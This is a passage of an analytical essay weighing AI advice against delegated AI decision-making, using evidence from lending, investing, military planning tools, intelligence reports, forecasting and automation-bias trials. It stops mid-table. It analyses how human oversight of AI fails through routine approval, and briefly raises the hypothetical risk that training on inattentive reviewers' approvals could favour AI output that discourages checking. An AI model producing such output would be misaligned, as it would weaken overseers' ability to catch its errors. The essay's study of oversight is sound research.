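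Khoei also found that loans from fully automated lenders did worse during the pandemic than loans from lenders that used both methods. This comparison is weaker because the two groups may differ in other ways. Lenders also raised interest rates on automated loans, which may have caused some defaults. A current AI model with access to news could have taken restaurant closures into account, which a model limited to credit histories could not do. The pandemic results are stronger evidence against relying on a model without updating it than against automation in general.

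### Analysts who inform the model

In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an "AI analyst" and compared it with human stock analysts, then added the human analysts' forecasts to its data. The AI still made the final forecast. IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023) reports that the combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts, and beat the AI alone in most years. It also made far fewer extreme errors.

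According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the results, the human contribution was largest for companies with thinly traded shares, volatile earnings, a risk of financial distress or many intangible assets, such as brands and patents. The AI did best when information was plentiful and public. This resembles the pattern in supplier credit, where people helped most with companies that disclose little.

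Here, people improved the result by supplying information, without making the final decision. The combined model can learn how much weight to give each person's forecasts, whereas an analyst who makes the final decision may trust their own judgment too much. But forecasts are numbers, which a model can easily use. A warning that a chief executive seems dishonest is harder to use, although language models have made this easier.

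Human analysts also narrowed the AI's lead once new kinds of data became available, provided that their employers had built up their own AI capabilities. This suggests that analysts with AI tools can capture some of the AI's advantage, but it doesn't show how much, because no group of analysts received the AI analyst's forecasts and then made the final forecast.

### Advice that clients can refuse

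Robo-advisers use software to recommend or manage investments. Some, such as Wealthfront, offer a fully automated service, while Vanguard Personal Advisor adds access to human experts.

In 2021, Yang, Bauer and colleagues tested how closely clients of one of Germany's largest savings banks follow an AI's recommendations (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025). They trained a model to predict which personal loans would default, and 27 bankers used its risk ratings to recommend loans for customers to invest in. After seeing the ratings, the bankers still disagreed with the AI's recommendation 30% of the time. Their recommendations were about 3 points less accurate than the AI's, but the gap could have been due to chance. Each banker judged only ten loans, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

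The researchers then gave 130 of the bank's customers advice on ten loans and money to invest in them. They told some customers that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. On the loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers' final choices matched it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when the AI advised alone. The banker's involvement also raised customers' returns.

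A further online experiment suggested that customers followed the advice out of emotional trust. They did not seem to believe that a banker made it more accurate, since they followed it just as closely when told that it came from a banker alone. The banker's final say was therefore valuable because it persuaded customers, although it did not measurably improve accuracy.

Customers made the final decision in every group, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain from investing automatically. A rough calculation shows how large that gain could be. The AI alone and the bankers with AI each got seven of the ten recommendations right. Suppose customers are as likely to follow a wrong recommendation as a right one, and would be right half the time without advice.

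| Arrangement | Choices that match the advice | Choices that are right | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises, customer decides | 68% | 57% | 37% |
| AI and banker advise, customer decides | 79% | 62% | 58% |
| Advice takes effect automatically | 100% | 70% | 100% |

The banker would raise the captured share by more than half in this example. A bank that invests its customers' money automatically would not need a banker to persuade them of each choice, but might need one to persuade them to sign up. The banker could also make customers follow bad advice more closely, so a poor model would do them more harm than if the AI had advised alone.

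### Funds and models that choose shares

Quantitative ("quant") funds choose investments with computer models, and their recent results in China look like strong evidence for delegation. ChinaTechNews' *China's Quantum Funds Surge in Popularity as AI Outperforms Human Traders* (2026), which is about quant funds despite its headline, reports that they beat human traders by more than 20 percentage points in 2025. Their assets have more than doubled in less than a year, to over 2.6 trillion yuan. Shanghai Minority Asset Management, which used to rely on human stock-pickers, has switched to AI agents.

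One good year can't establish that quant models choose shares better than people do. The two kinds of fund may hold different kinds of shares, and if the gap between their returns often swings by 20 points from one year to the next, a lead of that size isn't remarkable. The average return of over 70% at one leading firm, Ningbo Lingjun, is even weaker evidence, because it was the highest in the rankings and some firm will come first every year, even by chance. The comparison is also between quant funds and traditional stock-pickers, so it doesn't show how well a manager would do if they received a quant model's recommendations and approved each purchase.

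General-purpose AI models had very uneven results in a test of share trading. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes the test, in which researchers at Tsinghua University had several models trade Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to 10 April 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3% and Kimi lost 24.2%, while the main Chinese share index returned 36.9%. Tests on past prices can overstate a model's skill if it learned in training what happened next, so the researchers removed information that would identify the companies.

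This makes the test fairer, but it doesn't show that Qwen can pick shares. Suppose ten models chose shares at random, and their returns averaged the same as the index with a standard deviation of 25 points. The best of the ten would beat the index by about 38 points on average, compared with Qwen's lead of 48. An investor would also have had to choose Qwen over Kimi in advance. The two finished 110 points apart, so that human decision could matter far more than whether someone approved the trades afterwards.

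### When rivals use the same model

A model that every competitor has can make a person's own knowledge more valuable. Suppose two lenders use the same model, which gives each of 100 borrowers a 10% chance of default, and competition pushes interest rates down until they just cover expected losses. One lender's officers can tell that 20 of the borrowers have only a 5% chance of default, and they win those borrowers with a slightly lower rate. The other 80 have an average default risk of 11.25%, so a rival that lets the model decide will lose money if it lends to them at rates that assume 10%. Leaving the final decision to people is a competitive advantage here, and the captured share can exceed one.

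This works only if the officers have real information. If they pick 20 borrowers by instinct, their company will undercharge those borrowers and lose money. That is roughly the danger in car loans, where underwriters charged less than the automated system did and had more defaults.

The suppliers in the slider experiment come close to this example, because every subscriber saw the same score for a given customer. The evidence on competition is mixed. In the working paper, Costello and colleagues found that suppliers with the slider had worse payment records on customers that many suppliers competed for. Total orders also grew more for suppliers with the slider than for other suppliers, so they may have knowingly taken risks to win sales. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), reports that the overall effects were stronger in competitive markets.

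In the London races, the information is public and every serious competitor can interpret it, so firms can get ahead only by being faster. A slower investor who knows something that others don't can still profit until they find out. A fund manager who has correctly judged that a company's new product will fail may have weeks to act, ample time for a person to approve the sale.

Conditions for Chinese quant funds may be becoming more like those in London. ChinaTechNews expects beating the market to become harder as more funds compete. If funds use similar models and find the same bargains, a fund that keeps human stock-pickers will give up less profit. But if the remaining profit goes to whichever fund trades first, a fund that waits for a person to approve each trade may capture none of it.

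## Evidence from intelligence and military staff work

Armed forces also compete on speed, but they publish far less data than stock exchanges do. Most of the public figures come from exercises and officials who want the software to succeed. Almost no public test compares how the same military system performs when it only advises and when it has delegated authority to decide. The evidence can therefore show how much AI helps a staff whose commander still decides, but not what share of the possible gain that is.

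### From collection to decision

Satellites, drones and human sources collect raw information. Analysts pick out what matters, interpret it and report it. A commander's staff then draws up several possible plans, which the US military calls courses of action. The commander chooses one, the staff turns it into orders, and new reports show what happened.

AI now shortens most of the work before the commander's decision. It can search images, sort and summarise reports, match tasks to available forces and draft plans. It does much less to shorten the wait for new information or the time troops and supplies take to move.

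### Maven and a staff of 20

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven Smart System, which gathers data from many sensors and highlights images for analysts to review. It also carries requests from analysts to decision-makers and on to units in the field, a process that is otherwise manual. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the corps with a cell from the Iraq war that is widely seen as the most efficient of its kind in US military history. The corps matched that cell's performance with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

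The study gives no measurements to support this comparison. It draws on interviews from June 2023 to February 2024 and a visit to one development exercise, and it doesn't define performance or list what the 2,000 people did. Some of their work may now happen outside the cell. Satellites and communications have also improved since the older cell operated, for reasons unrelated to AI. The corps was running exercises, while the older cell was fighting a war.

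People kept the final decisions. Analysts reviewed the highlighted images, soldiers chose which algorithms to use and switched some off when their accuracy fell, and requests went to the chain of command for approval. If the comparison is right, advisory use saved 1,980 of 2,000 staff, and full delegation could have saved at most 20 more. By this measure, advisory use captured at least 99% of the value.

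The share could be much lower if the army wants more decisions instead of a smaller staff. Its leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 decisions an hour. If each approval took six minutes, as in the earlier queue example, this would require at least 100 approvers, five times the number of people in the cell. If all 20 people in the cell worked only on approvals, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

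Maven's use has since spread. The Pentagon has decided to make it a formal programme, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). An intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division has used it to build tools that combine data on personnel and equipment. The battalion's leaders told DefenseScoop that these tools reduce staff work, which is plausible but based on their impression rather than measurement.

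### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Companies and Air Force programmers had about two weeks to build software that proposed options to battle managers, the staff who coordinate aircraft and other forces during an operation. Officials released these results:

| Round | Speed | Quality |
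|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Staff worked seven times as fast with AI | AI's errors about as common as people's |
| DASH 2 | AI produced 10 options in about 8 seconds, people 3 in about 16 minutes | AI's errors about as common as people's |
| DASH 3 | AI took under a minute, people about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's options were workable, and 48% of people's |

The first round is the clearest test of advisory use. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes how a US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. With AI, they dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the staff used AI in the second scenario.

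Two officials gave different figures for how fast AI was in the second round. The times in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By those times, AI was 120 times as fast at producing a set of options. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said it was 16 times as fast in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. They may have timed different things.

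Claude also warned that some of the AI's plans would have failed for subtle reasons, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

Two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per option, one person would need nearly 17 hours to read one tool's options. The software also ranked its options. With so many, the ranking largely determines which ones anyone considers, which leaves the battle manager with less real authority.

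Having many options also makes human review more useful, because someone who wrongly rejects a good plan can pick another. Suppose 97% of an AI's plans are workable, and a reviewer rejects half of the unworkable ones and a fifth of the workable ones. If the reviewer replaces each rejected plan with another from the list and checks it too, about 98% of the plans that pass will be workable. In a yes-or-no decision, the same reviewer would cut accuracy from 97% to 79%. The benefit disappears if every plan on the list has the same flaw, and each extra check takes time.

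The third round's results look best for AI, but the comparison favoured the tools. The 97% in Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for human performance in general. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Most had trained for air operations but also had to plan for land, sea, space and cyberspace, using about 20 pages of new material. The company with the best tool had reformatted all of this material for its software. A staff working on familiar problems would probably have done better, and the tool might have done worse with unprepared data.

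Proposing plans is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's method for producing a plan that units can carry out. If each step took a staff 20 minutes and the commander took five minutes to approve the result, the whole process would take 265 minutes. Using AI to cut one step to a minute would shorten the process by only 7%. Cutting all 13 steps to a minute each would shorten it to 18 minutes with the commander's approval, or 13 minutes if the decision were delegated to AI. Keeping the commander's approval would therefore still save 247 of the 252 minutes that delegation would save, or 98%.

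An experiment in May 2026 covered more of the process by linking three tools from different companies. One identified and sorted what was happening, another matched forces to each situation, and the third drafted plans. The analysis was still under way when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. One officer reported completing five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that a single task used to take. This gain, which rests on one person's account, is smaller than those officials reported for single tools in the second and third rounds, as one would expect when the measured time includes more of the work. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, about another 2026 round, gives no performance figures.

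### Intelligence reports by machine

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps for the US government, sends some reports that nobody has checked. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in 2025 that these are labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the label shows whether AI interpreted the image, distributed the report or both. The reports' readers include senior commanders and the president.

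The agency has therefore delegated the decision to publish, while commanders still decide what to do about the report. But a commander who can't check the analysis has to trust it or ask for another, so an unchecked error can affect the commander's decision even though no one delegated that decision. Whitworth said the label helps readers judge the risk and ask questions. He also said a person may need to double-check the AI's work on targeting, warnings of attack and the safety of navigation. This is a form of selective automation that chooses cases for human review by how much harm a mistake could do, as well as by how confident the AI is.

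It is less clear what the CIA has delegated. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in an April 2026 speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved, but *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls the report "AI-assisted". The AI was an adviser if an analyst reviewed the report before it went out, and had delegated authority if nobody did.

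Ellis described the agency's next step as advisory. AI "coworkers" will help draft key judgements, edit text and compare it with the agency's standards, but will not "do the thinking" for analysts. That division may be hard to maintain, since drafting a judgement involves much of the thinking behind it. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Neither Ellis nor Whitworth gave figures for accuracy or time saved.

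### Forecasts by people and models

Geopolitical forecasting provides better evidence, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, ran a competition to test whether adding computer models could improve on human forecasts. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry called SAGE, which answered 398 questions, such as what petrol would cost in Nairobi in a given month.

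The competition used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. SAGE scored 0.3065 and the best human-only system scored 0.3398, so the combination reduced error by about 10%.

Very little of this improvement came directly from the models' forecasts. SAGE drew on its 547 forecasters and the 538 in the human-only group, so it had about twice as many people. In Benjamin and colleagues' reconstruction, about 31% of the improvement came from a better formula for combining human forecasts, 66% from the additional forecasters and 3% from adding the models' forecasts at the end. The models also helped indirectly, because some of the additional forecasters had seen the models' predictions. On questions where SAGE's strongest model was available, the combined forecasts of groups who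 could see model predictions had about 6% less error than those of groups who couldn't, but this difference could have been due to chance.

As with the Kenyan entrepreneurs, advice helped only people who were already good at the task, and average forecasters gained nothing from seeing the models' predictions. On their own, the two main models did better than the average of people's forecasts but slightly worse than the best way of combining them. The models were simple statistical tools that mostly extended past trends, so these results are a poor guide to current AI.

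When Benjamin and colleagues randomly deleted some of the competition's human forecasts, accuracy fell less if the models' forecasts were included. An agency with more questions than analysts could therefore assign fewer analysts to each question if it also used models. In SAGE, however, a formula rather than a person produced the final forecast. It combined the individual forecasts and gave a model as much weight as four or eight average people, depending on the question.

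AI forecasters have improved a lot. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a test called ForecastBench. Combining its forecasts with market prices was also more accurate than using the prices alone. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* extended the finding to several models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with human scores from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is fair.

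Even if people and AI forecast equally well, that doesn't show whether a person should approve the AI's forecast. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) tested people alone, people with AI and AI alone. A team's own abilities predicted its success with AI better than the model's test scores did. This fits the IARPA result, but only 14 teams had AI, divided among four models, so the study provides little evidence about differences between the models.

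One way to keep the final decision with people is to have them judge before they see the AI's answer. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person chooses between their answers. In six datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

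Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The method is right 82.6% of the time, better than the AI alone, and uses an average of 1.38 people per question. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the method is right 86.8% of the time. That captures 84% of the AI's advantage over a single person, but involving the second person now makes the results worse than the AI's own. The method beats the AI alone only if the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. That threshold would be lower if people and AI tended to make the same mistakes, as they might when both rely on the same reports.

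### Seconds, hours and the opponent's pace

Air and missile defence is the clearest case against having a person approve each decision. Suppose a ship detects a low-flying missile 27 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, which gives the crew 90 seconds. A 20-second approval may be quick enough for one missile, but if ten arrive together and one officer approves each response in turn, the last approval comes after 200 seconds. Navies have long fitted ships with guns that can detect and fire at incoming missiles automatically. The crew decides when to switch the automatic mode on and off but doesn't approve each shot.

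The argument about rivals extends this to slower decisions. Breaking Defense's report on the first DASH round compares a headquarters that decides faster to a runner who laps the competition. In the 13-step example, an opponent who dropped the commander's approval could produce 27 plans in six hours instead of 20. The extra plans could be decisive if each plan took effect at once and forced the other side to start again, as might happen in electronic jamming or a cyberattack. They would be worth much less if they were worse or if units couldn't carry them out in time.

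Most command decisions, by contrast, wait for things that dropping human approval would not speed up. The 82nd Airborne has to be able to deploy anywhere in the world within 18 hours. If a deployment takes that long, five minutes for approval adds less than 0.5%. A commander who needs a new picture of a port may have to wait for a satellite or drone to pass over it, and an advancing force may have to stop until fuel reaches it.

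Recent conflicts offer little evidence on either side. After the US strikes on Iran in 2026, a commentator told Fortune (2026) that their speed and volume would have been almost impossible without AI. This is an outsider's opinion, and it doesn't show whether human approval slowed anything down. In the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), John Ratcliffe credits technology with helping to find an American airman shot down over Iran. He also says the chance to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, lasted only minutes. He gives no figures for AI's part in either operation, and says people's choices will still set the agency's direction.

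A short window for action can give a misleading impression of how long people have to decide. In the Maduro operation, commanders presumably had much longer than a few minutes to decide whether to attempt it and on what conditions, even if the soldiers had to act almost immediately.

The need to wait for political consent is a weaker argument for keeping human approval than the need to wait for fuel or information, because consent is itself a human decision. A government that feared a faster opponent could consent in advance to a whole class of actions, much as a ship's crew does when it switches its guns to automatic.

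## Whether the human's final say stays real

A government that consents in advance to a whole class of actions at least knows that it has delegated them, whereas an organisation whose staff must approve each decision may think it has delegated nothing, even if they approve almost everything the AI proposes. Some critics therefore consider the choice between advice and delegated authority misleading. They argue that someone who approves nearly every recommendation has only formal authority, and that the AI is already making the decisions.

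The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) argues that AI can shape a decision even when a person makes it. A recruiter goes through an AI's shortlist, a credit officer looks at its risk score, and a procurement director picks from its ranking of suppliers. Each makes the final decision, but the AI has already determined which options they notice and which they never see. Their signatures show who was accountable, but not who shaped the decision. The article urges companies to record what the AI ranked, filtered or set as the default, as well as who approved the result.

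A careful reviewer of a very accurate AI would approve nearly everything, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that the critics are right. The better test of real authority is what reviewers do when a recommendation is wrong.

### What routine approval does to the captured share

The reviewer in the earlier override example rejected 30% of an AI's errors and 5% of its correct recommendations. These overrides made decisions worse when the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, people working without it would be right in 800, and the reviewer gradually stops reading.

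| | Reads every case | Reads one case in ten | Reads nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 45 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Right decisions | 885 | 898.5 | 900 |
| Captured share | 85% | 98.5% | 100% |

By this measure, the reviewer does better when less attentive, and presumably approves faster too. But the reviewer's chance of stopping any particular error has fallen from 30% to 3%. If the organisation kept a person in charge to guard against a ruinous mistake, it still pays the reviewer's salary but has lost nine-tenths of that protection.

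An organisation needs evidence that its reviewers catch errors before it can use a high captured share as proof that human approval gives up little of AI's value, and also use that approval as proof that its use of AI is safe.

### Why people stop checking

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI makes people worse at supervising it. People who use an AI agent have to do their own work while judging the agent's plans, actions and explanations, which arrive too fast to read. After approving many routine requests, they stop looking closely. They also get less practice at the underlying work, so they are less able to recognise mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that needs a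 person.

Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from older kinds of automation or from programmers' accounts of their own fatigue. This evidence is a good reason to test whether oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails. They also describe a danger that is still mostly hypothetical. Developers often train AI on people's approvals, so if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favour output that discourages checking.

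People may also stop checking without being tired or biased, as Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show with a simple model. A person can accept the AI's answer or work out their own. A right decision earns them γ, a wrong one costs them β, and working out an answer takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, the person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

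P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a claims assessor gets 90% of a certain kind of claim right when checking them, and the AI gets 80% right. The assessor earns £3 for a right decision, loses £2 for a wrong one, and counts the effort of checking as a cost of £1. Accepting the AI's answer is worth 0.8 × £3 − 0.2 × £2 = £2.00 to the assessor. Checking is worth 0.9 × £3 − 0.1 × £2 − £1 = £1.50. The assessor is more accurate than the AI but still does better by accepting its answer, as long as the AI's accuracy is above 70%.

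Whether it matters that the assessor doesn't check depends on what the insurer has at stake. Checking makes a right decision 10 percentage points more likely, so it is worth £1 of effort if a right decision is worth at least £10 more to the insurer than a wrong one. For the assessor, the difference is only £5. If the difference for the insurer is also below £10, the assessor is right not to check. If it is £1,000, the insurer would benefit from a check that the assessor has little reason to make.

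Better AI widens the gap. If the AI were right 99% of the time and the assessor 99.9%, checking would cover the assessor's cost only if a right decision were worth at least £111 more than a wrong one.

### Trials with wrong advice

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when it is wrong, and the most direct way to measure it is to plant errors in the recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

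Physicians who received unaltered AI advice had an average diagnostic score of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. Their top-ranked diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors. Training and the freedom to ignore the AI were evidently not enough to protect physicians from its errors.

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If performance on those cases didn't suffer, the physicians still made the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. An AI deciding alone would presumably have got those cases wrong, so the physicians' final say made a substantial difference. But *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may have been right only because they never saw the advice. The advice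 was also wrong in half of the cases, far more often than a good AI's would be, and physicians who rarely see errors might be less alert to them.

Automation bias was less common in an experiment on reading pathology images. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) puts its frequency at about 7%, counting errors that participants would probably not have made without the AI, and finds that AI improved their performance overall. The bias was not more frequent under time pressure, but there were too few affected cases to rule out an effect. Time pressure may have made the bias more severe.

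In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people are less attentive when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, and checked their answers against the applicants' scores on an international skills test. He randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was almost always right, and told them how accurate their AI was. The table shows his estimates for the first three groups.

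| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53.1% | 73.9% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better AI, which is strong evidence that they paid more attention, but they didn't clearly open more sections of the applications. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily have been chance. Recruiters with the worse AI did better on a 10-point scale that also took account of their confidence, but the statistical significance of this result was borderline. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate. He also notes that the instructions gave different accuracy figures for the two systems but also described them in different words,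 so the wording might explain the results.

Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but the recruiters using it were right only about 74% of the time. Dell'Acqua's figures imply that they rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations, of which about 8 were wrong and 18 were right. They captured only about 17% of the gain they could have had by accepting every recommendation. Even recruiters who were told that their AI was almost never wrong rejected 15% of its recommendations.

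Routine approval is therefore not inevitable. The recruiters were professionals who reviewed 32 scored applications in an hour, while users of coding agents may approve that many commands in a morning, and they approve 97% of the commands they are asked about. People can also accept too many wrong recommendations while rejecting too many right ones, as these recruiters did. Urging them to override more often would lead them to reject more of both.

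### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One way to preserve a person's judgement is to have them record it before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people assessed skin conditions with help from an AI that explained its answers. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%. Physicians' accuracy held steady, but even they deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first.

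Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice can also reduce the benefit of good advice. In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, where the AI was usually right, physicians who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw its analysis first. An organisation might accept that loss in return for more protection when the AI fails.

In a hybrid confirmation tree, the first person never sees the AI's answer, and a second person settles any disagreement between that person and the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with ordinary AI advice across ten datasets, including skin cancer, colonoscopies, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. The method was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The researchers simulated it by combining more than 41,000 judgements that people had already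 made, so the comparison doesn't show how it would work in a busy office.

The improvement comes from how the two methods settle disagreements. People who disagreed with the AI and then saw its advice usually kept their own answer, adopting the AI's only 34% of the time when it was right and rejecting it 80% of the time when it was wrong. The second person in the confirmation tree sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

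The method is thus more accurate on average but worse at stopping the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, final decisions were right about 12 percentage points less often than with ordinary advice. When the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, they were right about 10 points more often. This trade-off is good if all errors do similar harm, but poor if the person is there to prevent a disaster. An organisation could instead require the first person and the AI to agree before it takes an irreversible action.

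Independent judgement also takes more of people's time. In the datasets, 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person, with an average of about a third. If the staff of the claims office in the first example can make 2,000 judgements a day, they could decide only about 1,500 claims this way. Their decisions would be more accurate, but they would decide a quarter fewer claims, and volume was already the office's main problem. On the other hand, nobody could sign off on a claim without reading it, because the first person has no recommendation to approve. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best people for the second judgement, since only the disputed cases reach them.

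### Paying people to check

Under the model by Holstein and colleagues, a bonus for people who work out the right answer themselves could cancel the incentive to accept a less accurate AI's answer. In the claims example, that bonus would be £1.11, the £1 cost of effort divided by the assessor's 90% accuracy.

In a test of the idea, 180 people had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. The first group earned 6p for each right answer. The second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to answer independently. The third earned 3p, plus 6p for a right independent answer on images where the AI's confidence was low.

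| | Usual pay | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Right answers in five minutes (approximate) | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

Both bonuses greatly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer but had a tiny effect on accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report both accuracy differences as statistically significant, but the differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which chance could ordinarily produce between groups of 60. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by about 7 points on the images where people were better than the AI. But people on this bonus also worked more slowly, so by a rough calculation they gave fewer right answers in total than those on the usual pay.

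Paying the bonus on every image encouraged gaming. Some participants chose to answer independently and then entered the AI's answer to collect the extra 3p. An employer who counted independent answers or overrides as proof of careful checking could encourage similar gaming.

The weakness that matters more for safety is that the targeted bonus pays nothing for checking cases where the AI is confident. Those include the cases where it is confidently wrong, which may be where the organisation most needs a human check.

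### Reviewing selected cases

Another remedy is to ask for fewer approvals and give each one more attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action as AI agents take on longer tasks. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, along with monitoring and batch review. It would relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable, but a long record of approvals isn't evidence of reliability if reviewers didn't read what they approved.

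An AI can also withhold the predictions most likely to be wrong and leave those judgements to people. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians from nine US states, who treated patients on paper for acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. In half of those six, the AI had made a potentially harmful prediction. Withholding some predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but it led clinicians to miss more conditions. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, an organisation that sends only selected cases to people also has to explain what a missing prediction means.

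### Laws that require a person

Many governments require a person to oversee automated decisions without asking whether the person can do it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. The evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies also create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt faulty algorithms and shifts blame for the harm to the operators who approved the decisions.

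Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that keeping a person in the loop is still the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government, including the White House's policy framework and new state bills.

Green proposes a stricter test for using an algorithm at all, rather than letting the algorithm decide. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the system. Some algorithms that agencies now use with a human signature would presumably fail this test, and the agencies would have to do without them.

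### What a rarely used veto is worth

Defenders of human approval can reply that even a rarely used veto may be valuable, partly because it makes someone responsible. A person who must sign has a reason to ask questions, and anyone harmed by the decision knows whom to complain to. But this works only if the person has the time and evidence to refuse. Otherwise, as Green warns, they take the blame for a decision they didn't control, and it would be fairer to blame the manager who chose the system and set the workload.

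The other reason is that a veto can stop a rare disaster. Suppose a company makes 100,000 AI-recommended decisions a year, and reviewers who cost £60 an hour spend a minute on each. One decision a year would lose the company £20 million. The reviewers are inattentive and have only a 10% chance of noticing it. They also block 1% of the good decisions, which costs £500 each time.

| | Per year |
|---|---|
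| Reviewers' time | £100,000 |
| Good decisions blocked | £500,000 |
| Average disaster losses prevented | £2,000,000 |

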